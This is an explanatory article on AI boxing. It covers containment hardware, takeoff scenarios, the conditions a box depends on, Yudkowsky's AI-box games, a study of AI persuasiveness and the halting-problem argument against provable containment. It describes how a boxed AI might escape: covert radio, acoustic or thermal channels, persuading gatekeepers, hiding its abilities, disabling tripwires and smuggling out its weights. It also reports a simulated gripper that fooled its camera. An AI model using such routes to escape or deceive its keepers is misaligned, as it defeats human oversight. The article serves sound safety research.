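# AI boxing: keeping an AI contained, and when that would matter

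## What it means to keep an AI in a box

AI boxing means isolating an AI system so that it can affect the world only through channels its keepers choose. In a typical proposal, a powerful program runs on a computer with no network connection and exchanges typed messages with one person or a small team. Some writers call this containment or confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats the three words as synonyms. The aim is to limit the harm a system can do before anyone knows whether its goals are safe.

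Most writing on AI boxing is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all intellectual tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field, and takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Babcock and colleagues describe a soft takeoff as one slow enough for people to learn about the AI by experiment. In a hard takeoff, capability rises very rapidly past a critical point, perhaps because the AI can do AI research as well as its makers and starts to improve itself. Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue what its makers intend.

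Gradual development is progress through many systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, with no step that marks the arrival of AGI. It is easy to confuse with a soft takeoff, which begins once AGI exists. Economic diffusion is the spread of AI through firms, households and governments, which give it access to their data and tools.

### The parts of a box

Boxing an AI starts with hardware, meaning the computers that run it and the room and power supply around them. The legal scholar John Danaher, summarising the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account for the think tank IEET, divides an AI into sensors that take information in, a processor, and actuators that act on the world. Keepers can remove the robot arms and the network cable, but the processor is harder to isolate. By shuffling electrons, it could generate radio waves that other devices pick up, so the box may need a Faraday cage,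 a metal enclosure that blocks them. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* adds that an AI could send Morse code by varying the speed of a cooling fan. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025), a scheme for holding many superintelligences in separate boxes, says builders must stop electromagnetic, acoustic and thermal leaks, among others, but leaves the construction of the boxes to others.

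Disconnecting the machine from the internet (an air gap) is only part of containing an AI. Babcock and colleagues point out that an air gap does not protect the tests researchers run on the AI, the systems that monitor it, or the hardware itself, where an AI might leave a dormant copy of its code. They therefore want barriers inside the box as well as around it.

The inputs are everything the keepers let in: training data, questions, files and instrument readings. Nothing leaves the box through an input, but inputs still carry risk, because an AI could use information about its keepers to manipulate them and information about the alarms to avoid setting them off. For this reason, Babcock and colleagues want developers to decide in advance what an AGI should not learn. Restricting the inputs to a narrow subject may not help much. Danaher reports Bostrom's worry that a superintelligence could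 infer a good deal about other things even from a data set confined to peptide chemistry.

A boxed AI may be allowed to output anything from a single "yes" or "no" on a teletype to ordinary prose or computer code that somebody will run. Allowing a wider range of outputs makes the system more useful to its keepers, but also gives it more ways to influence them.

A gatekeeper is a person who talks to a boxed AI and can decide to release it. Others may read the AI's words without that authority, such as a technician who opens a log file. Babcock and colleagues list messages to untrained staff among the channels that a designer has to find and close.

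Discussions of boxing often leave out the last part, the rule for opening the box. In a mailing-list exchange, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2002) described the rule he kept hearing from advocates of boxing: the AI stays inside until it "convinces us that it's Friendly". Under that rule, the AI's release depends on its own testimony. At the other extreme, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as advising in 2012 that nobody should let an AI out under any circumstances. Yet the 2017 guidelines, which Yampolskiy co-wrote, present containment as a temporary tool for testing an AGI while its makers work on better protections. Permanent confinement and temporary testing could use the same physical barriers, but their release rules differ, and so does what the people running them are supposed to find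 out.

The EA Forum defines boxing as constructing an AI's environment "so as to minimize its interaction with the outside world", which doesn't specify how little contact counts as a box. Babcock and colleagues speak of light, medium and heavy containment. Whether the keepers chose the system's channels to the outside is a better test than how many it has. A system with ten channels is in a box if its keepers know about, watch and can close all of them, but a system with even one channel they overlooked is not.

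### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists studied a version of this problem long before there was an AI that might need containing. Butler Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program without it passing the customer's data to its owner. The program could write the data to a file that the owner can read, or encode it in the bill. It could also vary its load on the machine, so that a second program running alongside reads a message in the slowdowns. Lampson called a path of that kind a covert channel, one "not intended for information transfer at all". He wrote that forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but that such total isolation was "quite impractical", because even routine requests to the operating system can leak. He proposed instead that the customer dictate everything the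 program puts into the bill and every other legitimate or covert channel or, with less effort, tolerate a small leak and limit its size. A boxed AI may have to recruit an accomplice outside, whereas Lampson's program already had one in its owner, who knew the code.

Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, applied the question to superhuman minds. The nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler had argued that people could hold such minds within rules or physical confinement and safely use their results. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, replied that "confinement is intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in their house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. (At that ratio, a year for the prisoner takes about 32 seconds for the masters.) Over some years of the prisoner's own time,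 he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. The argument depends on the difference in speed and on masters who keep taking advice. On the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, Yudkowsky (1998) raised four more objections to containment: software has flaws, people are open to persuasion, hardware leaks in physical ways that software cannot prevent, and heavy security would slow an AI so much that less scrupulous groups would have theirs ten years earlier. By 2002, he was playing the AI in chat games against human gatekeepers to support his point about persuasion (*AI-Box Experiments*). Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes boxing as putting the system in "an environment in which it is unable to cause harm", and classes it as one of several methods of capability control.

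### What boxing is not

Bostrom's scheme, which Alfonseca and colleagues summarize, has two branches. Capability control limits what an AI can do. Besides boxing, it includes incentives (making the AI depend on rewards that people control), stunting (giving it poor hardware or poor data) and tripwires (triggers that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous). Motivation selection shapes what the AI tries to do, for example by programming ethical principles into it.

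Alignment falls under motivation selection. If it succeeds, the AI will behave well on any computer that runs it, whereas a box constrains an AI only while the AI is inside. Lampson wrote of ordinary programs that being confined is "not an intrinsic property of a program but a constraint" on it while it runs. This is why Babcock and colleagues say that an AGI that had learned human values and let people find and fix its bugs would not need a container. Their container is for the period before anyone has built such an AGI. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, suggests that boxing, stunting and tripwires "seem to just stall a superintelligence", and that somebody less careful may meanwhile build an unconstrained one that overtakes it. The notes add that this may be too pessimistic, since a controlled AI could still help people reach a more stable situation.

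A box restricts an AI the whole time it runs, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, while an off switch stops an AI that is already running. A system can have one without the other. A chatbot with millions of users is unboxed even if it has a reliable off switch, and a sealed machine is still boxed if nobody can reach the plug. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) treats shutdown, containment and tripwires as different approaches but also combines them, using an inner sandbox made slightly weak on purpose so that an AI with nearly dangerous abilities could break out of it. Babcock and colleagues suggest that containment could also protect tripwires, since an AI with full control of its hardware might disable them unless barriers inside the box kept it away.

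Refusing user requests is also different from boxing. When a chatbot declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, its developer is worried about what the user might do. Refusals don't determine what the model is connected to. A model that refuses every harmful request may still have free access to a company's network, and a model can be isolated in a sealed room without refusing anything.

Guarding a model's weights takes much the same equipment as boxing, but its purpose is to keep thieves out, while boxing is meant to keep the AI from acting on the outside world. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model. *Guillotine* (2025), a design for hypervisors (software that hosts and supervises other programs) that could hold a malicious AI, distinguishes its task from that of a well-known analysis by Sella Nevo and others, which examined how thieves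 could steal weights and defined five levels of security for the place where a model runs. *Guillotine* addresses the more general problem of a program that is itself hostile. Even if no thief gets in, such a model may be sending instructions to machines all over the world. The two tasks overlap in one scenario, when an AI tries to smuggle out its own weights.

### Five cases

Suppose someone buries a running computer in concrete, with an AI on it and a power cable as the only connection. Nothing the AI computes can reach anybody, apart from heat and whatever an observer could read off the electricity meter. The definition covers this case, because the keepers have chosen to have no channels, but the box is useless because nobody can read any output from it. Dan Fabulich (2000) told the Extropians list that an AI with no means of communicating is "a giant space heater", and that its owners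 might as well terminate it. Alfonseca and colleagues make the same complaint about a superintelligence in a Faraday cage, since complete isolation gives up the benefits it was built to provide.

The standard picture of a boxed AI is an oracle, a system that may only answer questions. One person asks the questions using a keyboard and reads the answers on a screen. The box stops the system from acting directly, such as by sending an email, moving money or copying itself to another computer, but its answers can still have consequences outside the box. If the reader builds a device from the AI's design, the AI has affected the world through a channel its keepers chose. Whether they understood the design depends on how well one person can judge the work of something more intelligent. Danaher's summary of Bostrom also identifies the human as the weak point, because people can be manipulated.

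A model that its developer trains offline and later sells is boxed for part of its life. During training it can't reach anyone outside the laboratory, which protects the public from anything it might do while it is learning and gives the developer time to test it. Once it is sold, the customers decide what it connects to. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* models boxing as a game that ends when the AGI escapes or when its makers deploy it outside the box, and puts both events in the same step. Both end containment, but a sale comes after whatever the developer managed to learn in the meantime. A model trained offline can still have had plenty of opportunity to learn about people and computers if it trained on a stored copy of much of the internet. Yudkowsky noted during the 2002 debate that some participants wanted the opposite order, in which the AI is trained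 with exposure to the outside and then put in the box.

The hardest case for the definition is a model that customers rent over the internet. They send requests to the developer's data centre and get text or code back, and the weights never leave the building. Keeping the weights gives the developer real power, since it can watch the traffic, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. But a customer can connect the model's answers to a mailbox, a code repository or a payment system, and the model then acts there through commands that the customer's software carries out. A customer who only reads the answers has something close to an oracle. The developer still has not boxed the model, however secure the data centre is, because it controls only the channel to its customers and they decide what else the model can reach.

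*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls the containment of risky systems "a growing challenge" as AI becomes more agentic (able to carry out multi-step tasks by itself) and gains access to the internet. It counts as containment research on monitoring an AI at work and intervening even when the AI actively tries to subvert the safeguards. This is a loose use of the term, because such measures supervise a system that still has many channels open. They can be worth having where a box is not possible, but they depend on the supervisor noticing trouble in time.

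Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model. The developer cannot contain the model after releasing it, because it has no list of the copies and no way to shut them off. Anyone who holds a copy can still box it, but that does not contain the other copies. For example, a hospital could run its copy on a disconnected machine and let only two doctors read the answers.

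## The case for a box and the six conditions it rests on

Advocates of boxing have often put their case in a sentence or two, as if it were obvious. The imaginary advocate on Yudkowsky's web page about his chat games needs only two: keep the AI in sealed hardware until its makers think it is safe. Spelled out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. An AI far more capable than people could do enormous and permanent harm if its goals were wrong.
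2. When such an AI first runs, its builders won't know whether its goals are wrong.
3. Before it runs, there is nothing so dangerous to contain, and once it runs, all of the danger is in that one system.
4. The builders can start the AI inside an enclosure and keep it there.
5. While it is inside, they can find out whether it is safe, or get answers from it that protect the world from other AIs like it.
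6. So they should build it inside an enclosure, and release it only after that, if at all.

The first two premises are common to most arguments about the dangers of advanced AI. *Thinking inside the box*, a paper on oracles, summarizes the first. It finds no strong reason to treat human-level intelligence as an upper limit, and warns that a superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future according to goals that may be flawed. A thought experiment about a paperclip factory usually illustrates the second. Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, retold it in an interview published by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (2020). Someone tells a very capable AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The order sounds harmless, but it gives the AI reason to seize other people's resources and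 to stop anyone from switching it off.

The next three premises, about how AI arrives and what its keepers can do with it, hold only under six conditions. The argument's advocates mostly left these conditions unstated, so the list comes from analyzing the argument.

1. Single moment: the dangerous ability arrives in one step.
2. Single place: one project has it, or very few do.
3. Recognition: the builders know what they have, either beforehand or at once.
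4. Closed start: the system begins in isolation, and nothing like it is already outside.
5. A box that holds: the enclosure works for long enough.
6. A use for what the box provides: the keepers can turn the time or the answers into something that ends the need for a box.

### What fails without each condition

If AI becomes dangerous gradually, a developer has no obvious point at which to start boxing it. For example, a developer's model might be able to write a convincing scam email one year, break into a company's network with an expert's help the next, and do it without the expert the year after. Boxing the first model would lock up a fairly harmless product for years, but by the time the third exists, the second has been in use outside a box for a year. Waiting for AGI wouldn't solve this. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that the first system able to do everything a person can do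 might already far outperform people at most tasks, in which case AGI would arrive well after the danger began.

A box contains only one project's AI, so the classic case works best with one project, and tolerably with a handful that all agree to use boxes. If two laboratories reach the ability within a month of each other and only one uses a box, the other's AI is still uncontained. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a question-and-answer thread that followed the interview, a reader asked Garfinkel whether a lead of a few months might be enough for the first group to pull decisively ahead. He replied that smoother progress makes it harder to see how one group could get far ahead, though he was unsure how uneven progress would have to be for that to happen. He also wouldn't rely on several badly misaligned systems to keep one another in check, just as endangered gorillas shouldn't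 rely on warring human communities to do so.

Recognition matters because somebody has to decide to use the box. A team might expect a modest upgrade, train it on ordinary networked machines and ship it on schedule. Three weeks later, a customer might find that it can do something nobody had thought to test. The team may have had an excellent box but seen no reason to use it. It could guard against this by boxing every new model until tests clear it, but then it would bear the burden of containment for every model, and its safety would depend on the quality of the tests. The problem is worse if progress is smooth, because then, as Garfinkel wrote, the line between having AGI and not having it is either blurry or somewhat arbitrary.

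A closed start can fail in two ways. The new system may have been in contact with the world from the beginning, perhaps because it learned by browsing the live internet. Or it may be fully isolated while other systems nearly as capable are not. For example, a company might box its latest model while last year's version, almost as capable, runs payroll at four hundred other firms. The box then protects the public only from what the new model can do that the old one can't.

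Critics of boxing have mostly attacked the fifth condition. Yudkowsky, for example, argued that an AI could persuade its gatekeeper to let it out. How long the box has to hold depends on what the keepers are doing. A box that would fail after a year is good enough for a month of tests, but not for a two-year study.

A box can also hold perfectly and achieve very little. Suppose an oracle designs a vaccine and the keepers manufacture it. People are healthier, but a rival's unboxed AI is as dangerous as before, and the keepers still don't know whether they can let their own AI out. They have gained only delay against AI risk. Yudkowsky saw some value in delay. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he preferred a route on which the world ends a year later, when less cooperative groups get the technology, to one on which it ends immediately. That is a reason to want a careful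 leader, but it doesn't remove the need for a box.

Time links the conditions about place, holding and use. Let *U* be the time the keepers need to get what they want out of the boxed AI, *H* the time the box holds, and *L* the time they stay ahead of the next developer. If that developer won't use a box, the case for a box works only when *U* is smaller than both *H* and *L*. With such a rival one year behind, an eighteen-month study comes too late even in a box that would hold for ten years. The keepers would need a quicker study or a longer lead.

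### What a single moment does for the other conditions

The single-moment assumption is that AGI comes into being at one identifiable time, in one identifiable system. It makes three of the other conditions (single place, recognition and closed start) more likely, so the classic case can seem to rest on only one premise about how AI develops. But the assumption doesn't guarantee any of the three.

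The first condition concerns place. If the decisive step is a private insight, the team that has it will be the only one with the ability for a while. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes the related point that a discontinuity makes it more likely that one party gains a decisive strategic advantage and that there is a single important "deployment" event, though both arguably require a large discontinuity. But a sudden step may not be private. Garfinkel described to Lempel and colleagues a view that computing power drives progress, and that AI becomes transformative once there is enough of it. If that is right, developers who can buy the same chips might all build transformative AI within weeks of the first. A thief with a copy of the weights could have the ability the same day.

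A large jump is also easier to notice than a small one, because it stands out against years of modest results. But it could happen overnight in a training run that nobody is testing, or the AI could hide it. Howie Lempel raised the second possibility with Garfinkel as an objection he often heard, that a truly superintelligent AI would realise it should give no warning. In either case, the builders would carry on as before because they hadn't noticed the jump.

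For the closed start condition, a jump means that the previous generation was far weaker, so whatever is already outside is not much like the new system. But the jump might not happen in a closed system. It might happen in an update to an assistant that can already read and send mail from a million accounts.

The conditions can also hold when development is gradual. A government project with a ten-year lead could improve its AI by small steps inside a sealed site, with no rival close behind and no earlier version in public use. Gradual development therefore doesn't refute the classic case by itself, but it removes the main reason to expect all the conditions to hold together, so each needs its own evidence.

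### Sudden is not the same as fast

AI Impacts defines a discontinuity as an advance that raises some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would predict, and measures its size in years of progress at the previous rate. If a score has been rising by ten points a year and a new system raises it by fifty at once, that is a discontinuity of five years. A score that steadily doubles every month has no discontinuity, even though it will soon far exceed the first score.

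The same distinction applies to AI that helps to build better AI. AI Impacts points out that this feedback would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before, though it might come to look much like one to people. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* likewise counts progress as continuous if capability rises without sudden jumps, even if AI goes quickly from very powerful to incredibly powerful. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), top AI developers were saying by August 2026 that machines had reached the point of accelerating their own development. Their claim is about speed, so it is compatible with a long run of models each somewhat better than the last.

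Garfinkel also distinguishes how fast the world is changing from how abruptly that pace changes. Economies change far faster now than they did several centuries ago, but the speeding up took hundreds of years. In 2020 he told Lempel and colleagues that he saw at least a one in three chance of change eventually becoming radically faster. If it did, he put the chance of the transition taking about two years or less at under five percent. He admitted that he didn't really know where these numbers came from, but they show how someone can take fast progress seriously and still think a jump unlikely.

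Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had a similar disagreement in their 2008 debate. Both expected growth to become much faster, but, as Garfinkel describes it, they differed over how sudden, extreme and localized the increase would be. How localized it is matters most for boxing, because if very rapid growth is spread over thousands of firms, there is no single system to contain.

The speed of progress still matters to boxing, even without a jump. Suppose two developers are three months apart. If capability doubles every three years, the leader is barely ahead, but if it doubles every month, the leader's system is eight times as capable by the same measure. Fast, smooth progress can therefore give the leader some of the advantage that a jump provides in the classic case. It also gives the keepers less time to use that advantage, because the rival is still only three months behind.

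### The arrival of AGI and what comes after it

"Hard takeoff" can mean either of two things, which Garfinkel (2020) named separately in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*. Sudden emergence is the hypothesis that AGI systems appear abruptly. An explosive aftermath is a sudden transformation in what they can do once they exist. A wiki entry, *Sudden emergence*, describes the first as a discontinuity "to (rather than from) AGI".

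In the interview, Garfinkel called the sudden version the "brain in the box" scenario, borrowing the phrase from Yudkowsky. The box here is just the computer, whether or not anyone is trying to contain the system. In this scenario, AI systems are narrow and don't change the world much for a long time. Then, over perhaps a day or a month, one system appears that is about as smart as a person along most dimensions. Lempel asked whether the phrase also covered the explosion afterwards. Garfinkel said he mostly meant the arrival, and wanted to separate it from the question of whether a jump to something radically smarter would follow, which other writers had discussed extensively. He thought classic presentations of AI risk often took the sudden arrival for granted.

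He contrasted this with "smooth expansion", a form of gradual development in which individual systems also become more general, work over longer periods and need less supervision. The first system that can do everything a person can would then join many very capable systems, some of them already superintelligent in particular fields.

*Foom & Doom 1* describes the scenario that Yudkowsky and others used to discuss, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months. This scenario combines both hypotheses. The sudden arrival makes the conditions of place, recognition and the closed start easier to meet. The explosion makes boxing urgent, but it also makes the box less likely to hold, because within weeks the keepers may be guarding something much cleverer than they are.

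If AI arrives suddenly but no intelligence explosion follows, the boxed AI stays about as clever as its gatekeeper. Containing it would be a more ordinary security problem, and the keepers could take their time, though they might also learn less from it. The reverse case, in which AI arrives gradually and an explosion follows, is a bigger problem for the classic argument. When the explosion begins, systems nearly as good as the one that sets it off are already in use across the economy, and nobody can be sure which of them to box.

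Lempel suggested that a jump might naturally come when one AI system became more powerful than all the others combined, since the big feedback loops might start then. Garfinkel answered that if a single system could contribute more to AI progress than all the rest combined, some interesting jump must already have happened. An explosion confined to one machine therefore seems to require something like a sudden emergence first. If Garfinkel is right, the explosion can't be what concentrates AI in the single place that a box requires.

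### A clear purpose and nothing to practise on

The purpose of a box is clearest when AGI arrives suddenly. There is only one system to guard and the world outside is still safe, so the outcome depends on containing that system. But its keepers have no experience with anything like it. They would be testing their locks, alarms and interview procedures against a superhuman mind for the first time, when a failure could already be permanent.

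If progress is gradual, Garfinkel expects low-level versions of a safety problem to turn up before extreme ones, in systems that can fail without destroying the world. One early example was a simulated robot gripper that learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it seemed to be handling the object when it wasn't. Garfinkel wrote that there would be countless training runs over several years, for systems of intermediate ability in many fields, rather than a single decisive run. Developers could then try a technique on crude systems, see where it failed and adjust it, and use some of the intermediate systems to help watch the others.

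His point also applies to boxes, though he wasn't writing about them. A laboratory could put this year's model in an enclosure, pay people to help it get out, repair whatever failed and repeat the process with next year's model. By the time a really dangerous model came along, the laboratory would have a record of escapes to learn from. But when progress is gradual, people also tend to put the earlier models to work in the outside world, so the box the laboratory has learned to build has less left to protect.

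Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* comes close to stating this tension, though it is about the course of AI in general. Sudden progress would come with little warning, while gradual progress would leave time to test AIs slightly below human level and bring governments on board, but its outcome would depend on political and economic competition, with "no real locus of control".

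Practice on weaker systems might also fail to carry over to stronger ones. The obvious worry is an AI that hides its abilities until it no longer benefits from hiding them. Garfinkel told Lempel that less competent deception would probably show up first. He would also be surprised if safety techniques didn't carry forward at all, provided that capabilities rose continuously. His reassurance therefore doesn't cover a sudden jump. In that case, keepers could still rehearse with substitutes, such as hostile software or people playing the AI, as Yudkowsky did in his chat games. Such rehearsals can find a bad lock or a careless technician, but they can't show how well the box would contain something smarter than everyone involved.

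The argument starts from ignorance of a system's goals, which gradual progress would also reduce. Garfinkel gives the example of a cleaning robot rewarded only for removing dust. In the interview he imagined it ripping open a couch cushion to get at the dust inside. He wrote that its makers would see their mistake long before it could take over the world, and probably before it could work a door knob. If most bad goals come to light that early, fewer systems will become dangerous while their goals are still unknown, and there will be less need for a box. If advanced AI arrived suddenly, developers might have only an afternoon to notice such mistakes before a system became dangerous.

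In the thread under Garfinkel's post, a commenter who was thinking of writing a defence of sudden emergence doubted that it was worth the time. The commenter guessed that even if the piece tripled everyone's credence in the idea, it shouldn't change what people do by more than about ten percent, because many other things also determine which work is worth doing. Garfinkel encouraged the commenter to write it. He regarded sudden emergence as one of the biggest cruxes in how worried people are about AI, and thought it should affect which risks safety and governance researchers concentrate on, as well as careers and donations, though he didn't have a much more concrete picture of how. When someone asked later, the commenter still had not written the piece.

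Both were discussing AI risk as a whole. For boxing alone, the belief should matter more. A developer who expects a sudden arrival has to build and staff an enclosure before any sign that it is needed, and keep it ready through years of unimpressive results. One who expects gradual progress can start with a modest enclosure and improve it with each model, but should spend more on watching the systems it has already released.

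The low odds of a sudden arrival don't settle which developer has the better plan. Garfinkel thought it at least plausible that safety and governance researchers would do the most good by focusing on brain-in-a-box scenarios even if these were unlikely, though the idea made him uncomfortable for reasons he hadn't fully worked out. The argument for a box would be that it could matter most in a sudden arrival, when nobody would have time to build one from scratch.

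## Would a box hold?

Critics have given three main reasons to doubt that a box would hold for long enough. The AI might persuade its gatekeeper to let it out. Its keepers might never be able to prove that it is harmless, because no procedure can do that for every program. And some information has to leave the box, or there is no point in running the AI.

### Talking to the gatekeeper

Yudkowsky devised his chat games for people who told him that nothing an AI typed could make them release it. He held that a "transhuman" mind, one well beyond human ability, could take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. He played the AI himself. If a human player could get out just by typing, a far more capable AI should find it easier.

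Yudkowsky played against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July. He promised to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in the box through at least two hours of private text chat. Both let him out. The players agreed on only two rules, the minimum time and secrecy about everything except the result. Yudkowsky wanted the secrecy so that nobody could read how a gatekeeper had lost and decide they would have done better.

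After the second game he wrote a fuller protocol. The AI player may lie within the story but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including plain stubbornness and dropping out of character, but has to keep talking until the time is up. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out, so accepting a blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to escape doesn't count.

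*Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three more games, which Yudkowsky played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into letting him out. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose. His overall record was three wins in five games. The later gatekeepers had much more money at risk, and Yudkowsky thought they were curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them. Three games are too few to show whether either difference mattered, though one gatekeeper opened the box with a large sum at stake.

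Other people have had mixed results. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) cites two replications, a mailing-list post by J. Corwin from July 2002 and a forum post by Tuxedage from September 2013, *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. Tuxedage reported one win as gatekeeper and one as the AI, but had lost a game that January and lost two more later in September. In the comments, Tuxedage called wins for the AI "definitely the exception rather than the norm". One commenter vaguely remembered a series of games in which every gatekeeper let the AI out except one, a fundamentalist Christian. Another thought these were the games in Corwin's post.

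In a later game, a software engineer called Datawitch was certain of winning as gatekeeper but lost to a housemate after about four hours. No money was at stake. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch concluded that "the persuasion power ladder goes much higher" than they had thought. Several readers were unimpressed, and two offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human player could get past them. Another, who had won as gatekeeper, wondered whether people don't write up games that end the way everyone expects.

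Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". A few honest counterexamples are enough to refute the claim that no words could ever move a determined person. But the games can't show how often a gatekeeper would give in, because the players volunteered, nobody has counted all the games, and the uneventful ones may have gone unreported. Because the games are secret, outsiders also can't tell why a gatekeeper gave in. One of Datawitch's readers pointed out that a gatekeeper might only have agreed to say that the AI got out, perhaps to draw attention to AI risk, and suggested that a trusted third party could read each log and publish a few facts about it. Something similar happened with Tuxedage's win, when a commenter reported having read the logs and found that both players kept to the rules.

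It is also hard to tell from the games whether a real box would hold. The gatekeepers knew that they were not releasing anything dangerous, so they had less reason to hold out than a real gatekeeper would. But, as Datawitch argued, the AI player had only a few hours, was not superintelligent and could win only if the gatekeeper chose to release it. The first difference made escape easier in the games than it would be in reality, the others made it harder, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

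The protocol also tests an unusually weak release rule. One person has sole power to open the box and may not consult friends or a committee. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. A real laboratory could require several signatures and an actual week's wait, which might have changed the outcome of the game Tuxedage won. When readers asked the gatekeeper, SoundLogic, whether they still stood by the decision to open the box, SoundLogic said that after a fair bit of thought they didn't, and described having gone through a "let the AI out of the box phase". Yudkowsky listed several versions of the game with committees, but left it to others to play them.

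### How persuasive AI is now

In the games, a person played the AI, but by 2026 researchers could measure how persuasive real AI systems were. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

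The researchers gave the human side a good deal of help. They found their best amateurs through a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The professional canvassers had typically held some 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performers in these groups could win up to £1,000. The AI still beat every group:

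| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | The AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's top performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

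These results don't measure the chance that a gatekeeper would open a box. The participants had no duty to resist, and moving someone 13 points on a policy question is much easier than getting them to break the central rule of their job. But the experiments do show that a gatekeeper could face a persuader better than a skilled human. They also suggest some ways to run a box.

Keepers who choose a box's channels can limit the length and speed of the AI's messages. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it lost its persuasive lead over coached debaters. The number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, which the researchers think explains most of the change. The slowed AI was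 still as persuasive as a coached debater, though, and a more capable system might need fewer words.

Gatekeepers also shouldn't rely on their sense of whether the AI is honest. Participants' impression that their partner had lied or made things up barely correlated (0.05) with the share of its claims that were false. This weakens any release rule that depends on the AI's testimony.

Waiting before a decision may help too. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But they didn't measure the effect after a day or a week, so a laboratory can't use the study to work out how long to wait.

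In reply, Babcock and colleagues propose restricting conversation as the AI becomes more capable. They would not let an untrusted AGI hold two-way conversations beyond some level of intelligence, and beyond a higher level they would handle even its log files with great care. At the extreme, the AI could answer only a few multiple-choice questions. They add in their 2017 guidelines that only a few people need to deal with the AI directly, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. Those people would still face whatever tricks the AI could devise.

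### Proving that a program is harmless

Suppose the gatekeeper can't be persuaded and will release the AI only after a proof that it is safe. The second argument against boxing is that no general method could supply that proof. Alfonseca and colleagues base this argument on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop when run on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and input.

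They describe a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that receives data *D* about the state of the world and can act on the world. To contain it, a control system must stop it from acting whenever it would harm people and let it act otherwise. The control system therefore needs a checker, Harm(*R*, *D*), that always finishes and always gives the right answer. The proof that no such checker exists goes as follows:

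1. Suppose there is a checker that works for every program and every input.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I* for which someone wants to know whether *T* halts.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* and, if that run ever ends, does something harmful.
4. Running *T* on *I* can't hurt anyone, because it is a calculation cut off from the outside world. So HaltHarm harms people if *T* halts on *I*, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
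5. Give HaltHarm to the checker. If the answer is "harmful", *T* halts. If it is "harmless", *T* never halts.
6. The checker has now solved the halting problem for any *T* and *I*. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there is no such checker.

To get from all programs to one superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the superintelligence could run any program as part of its own work. Checking it would then be as hard as checking every program, so they conclude that total containment is impossible.

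The mathematics is sound, and most of it is old. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. But the keepers of a box only need to know about one program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Engineers can also design a program to be easier to check, for example by building it from parts proven to have a property and combining them only in ways that preserve it.

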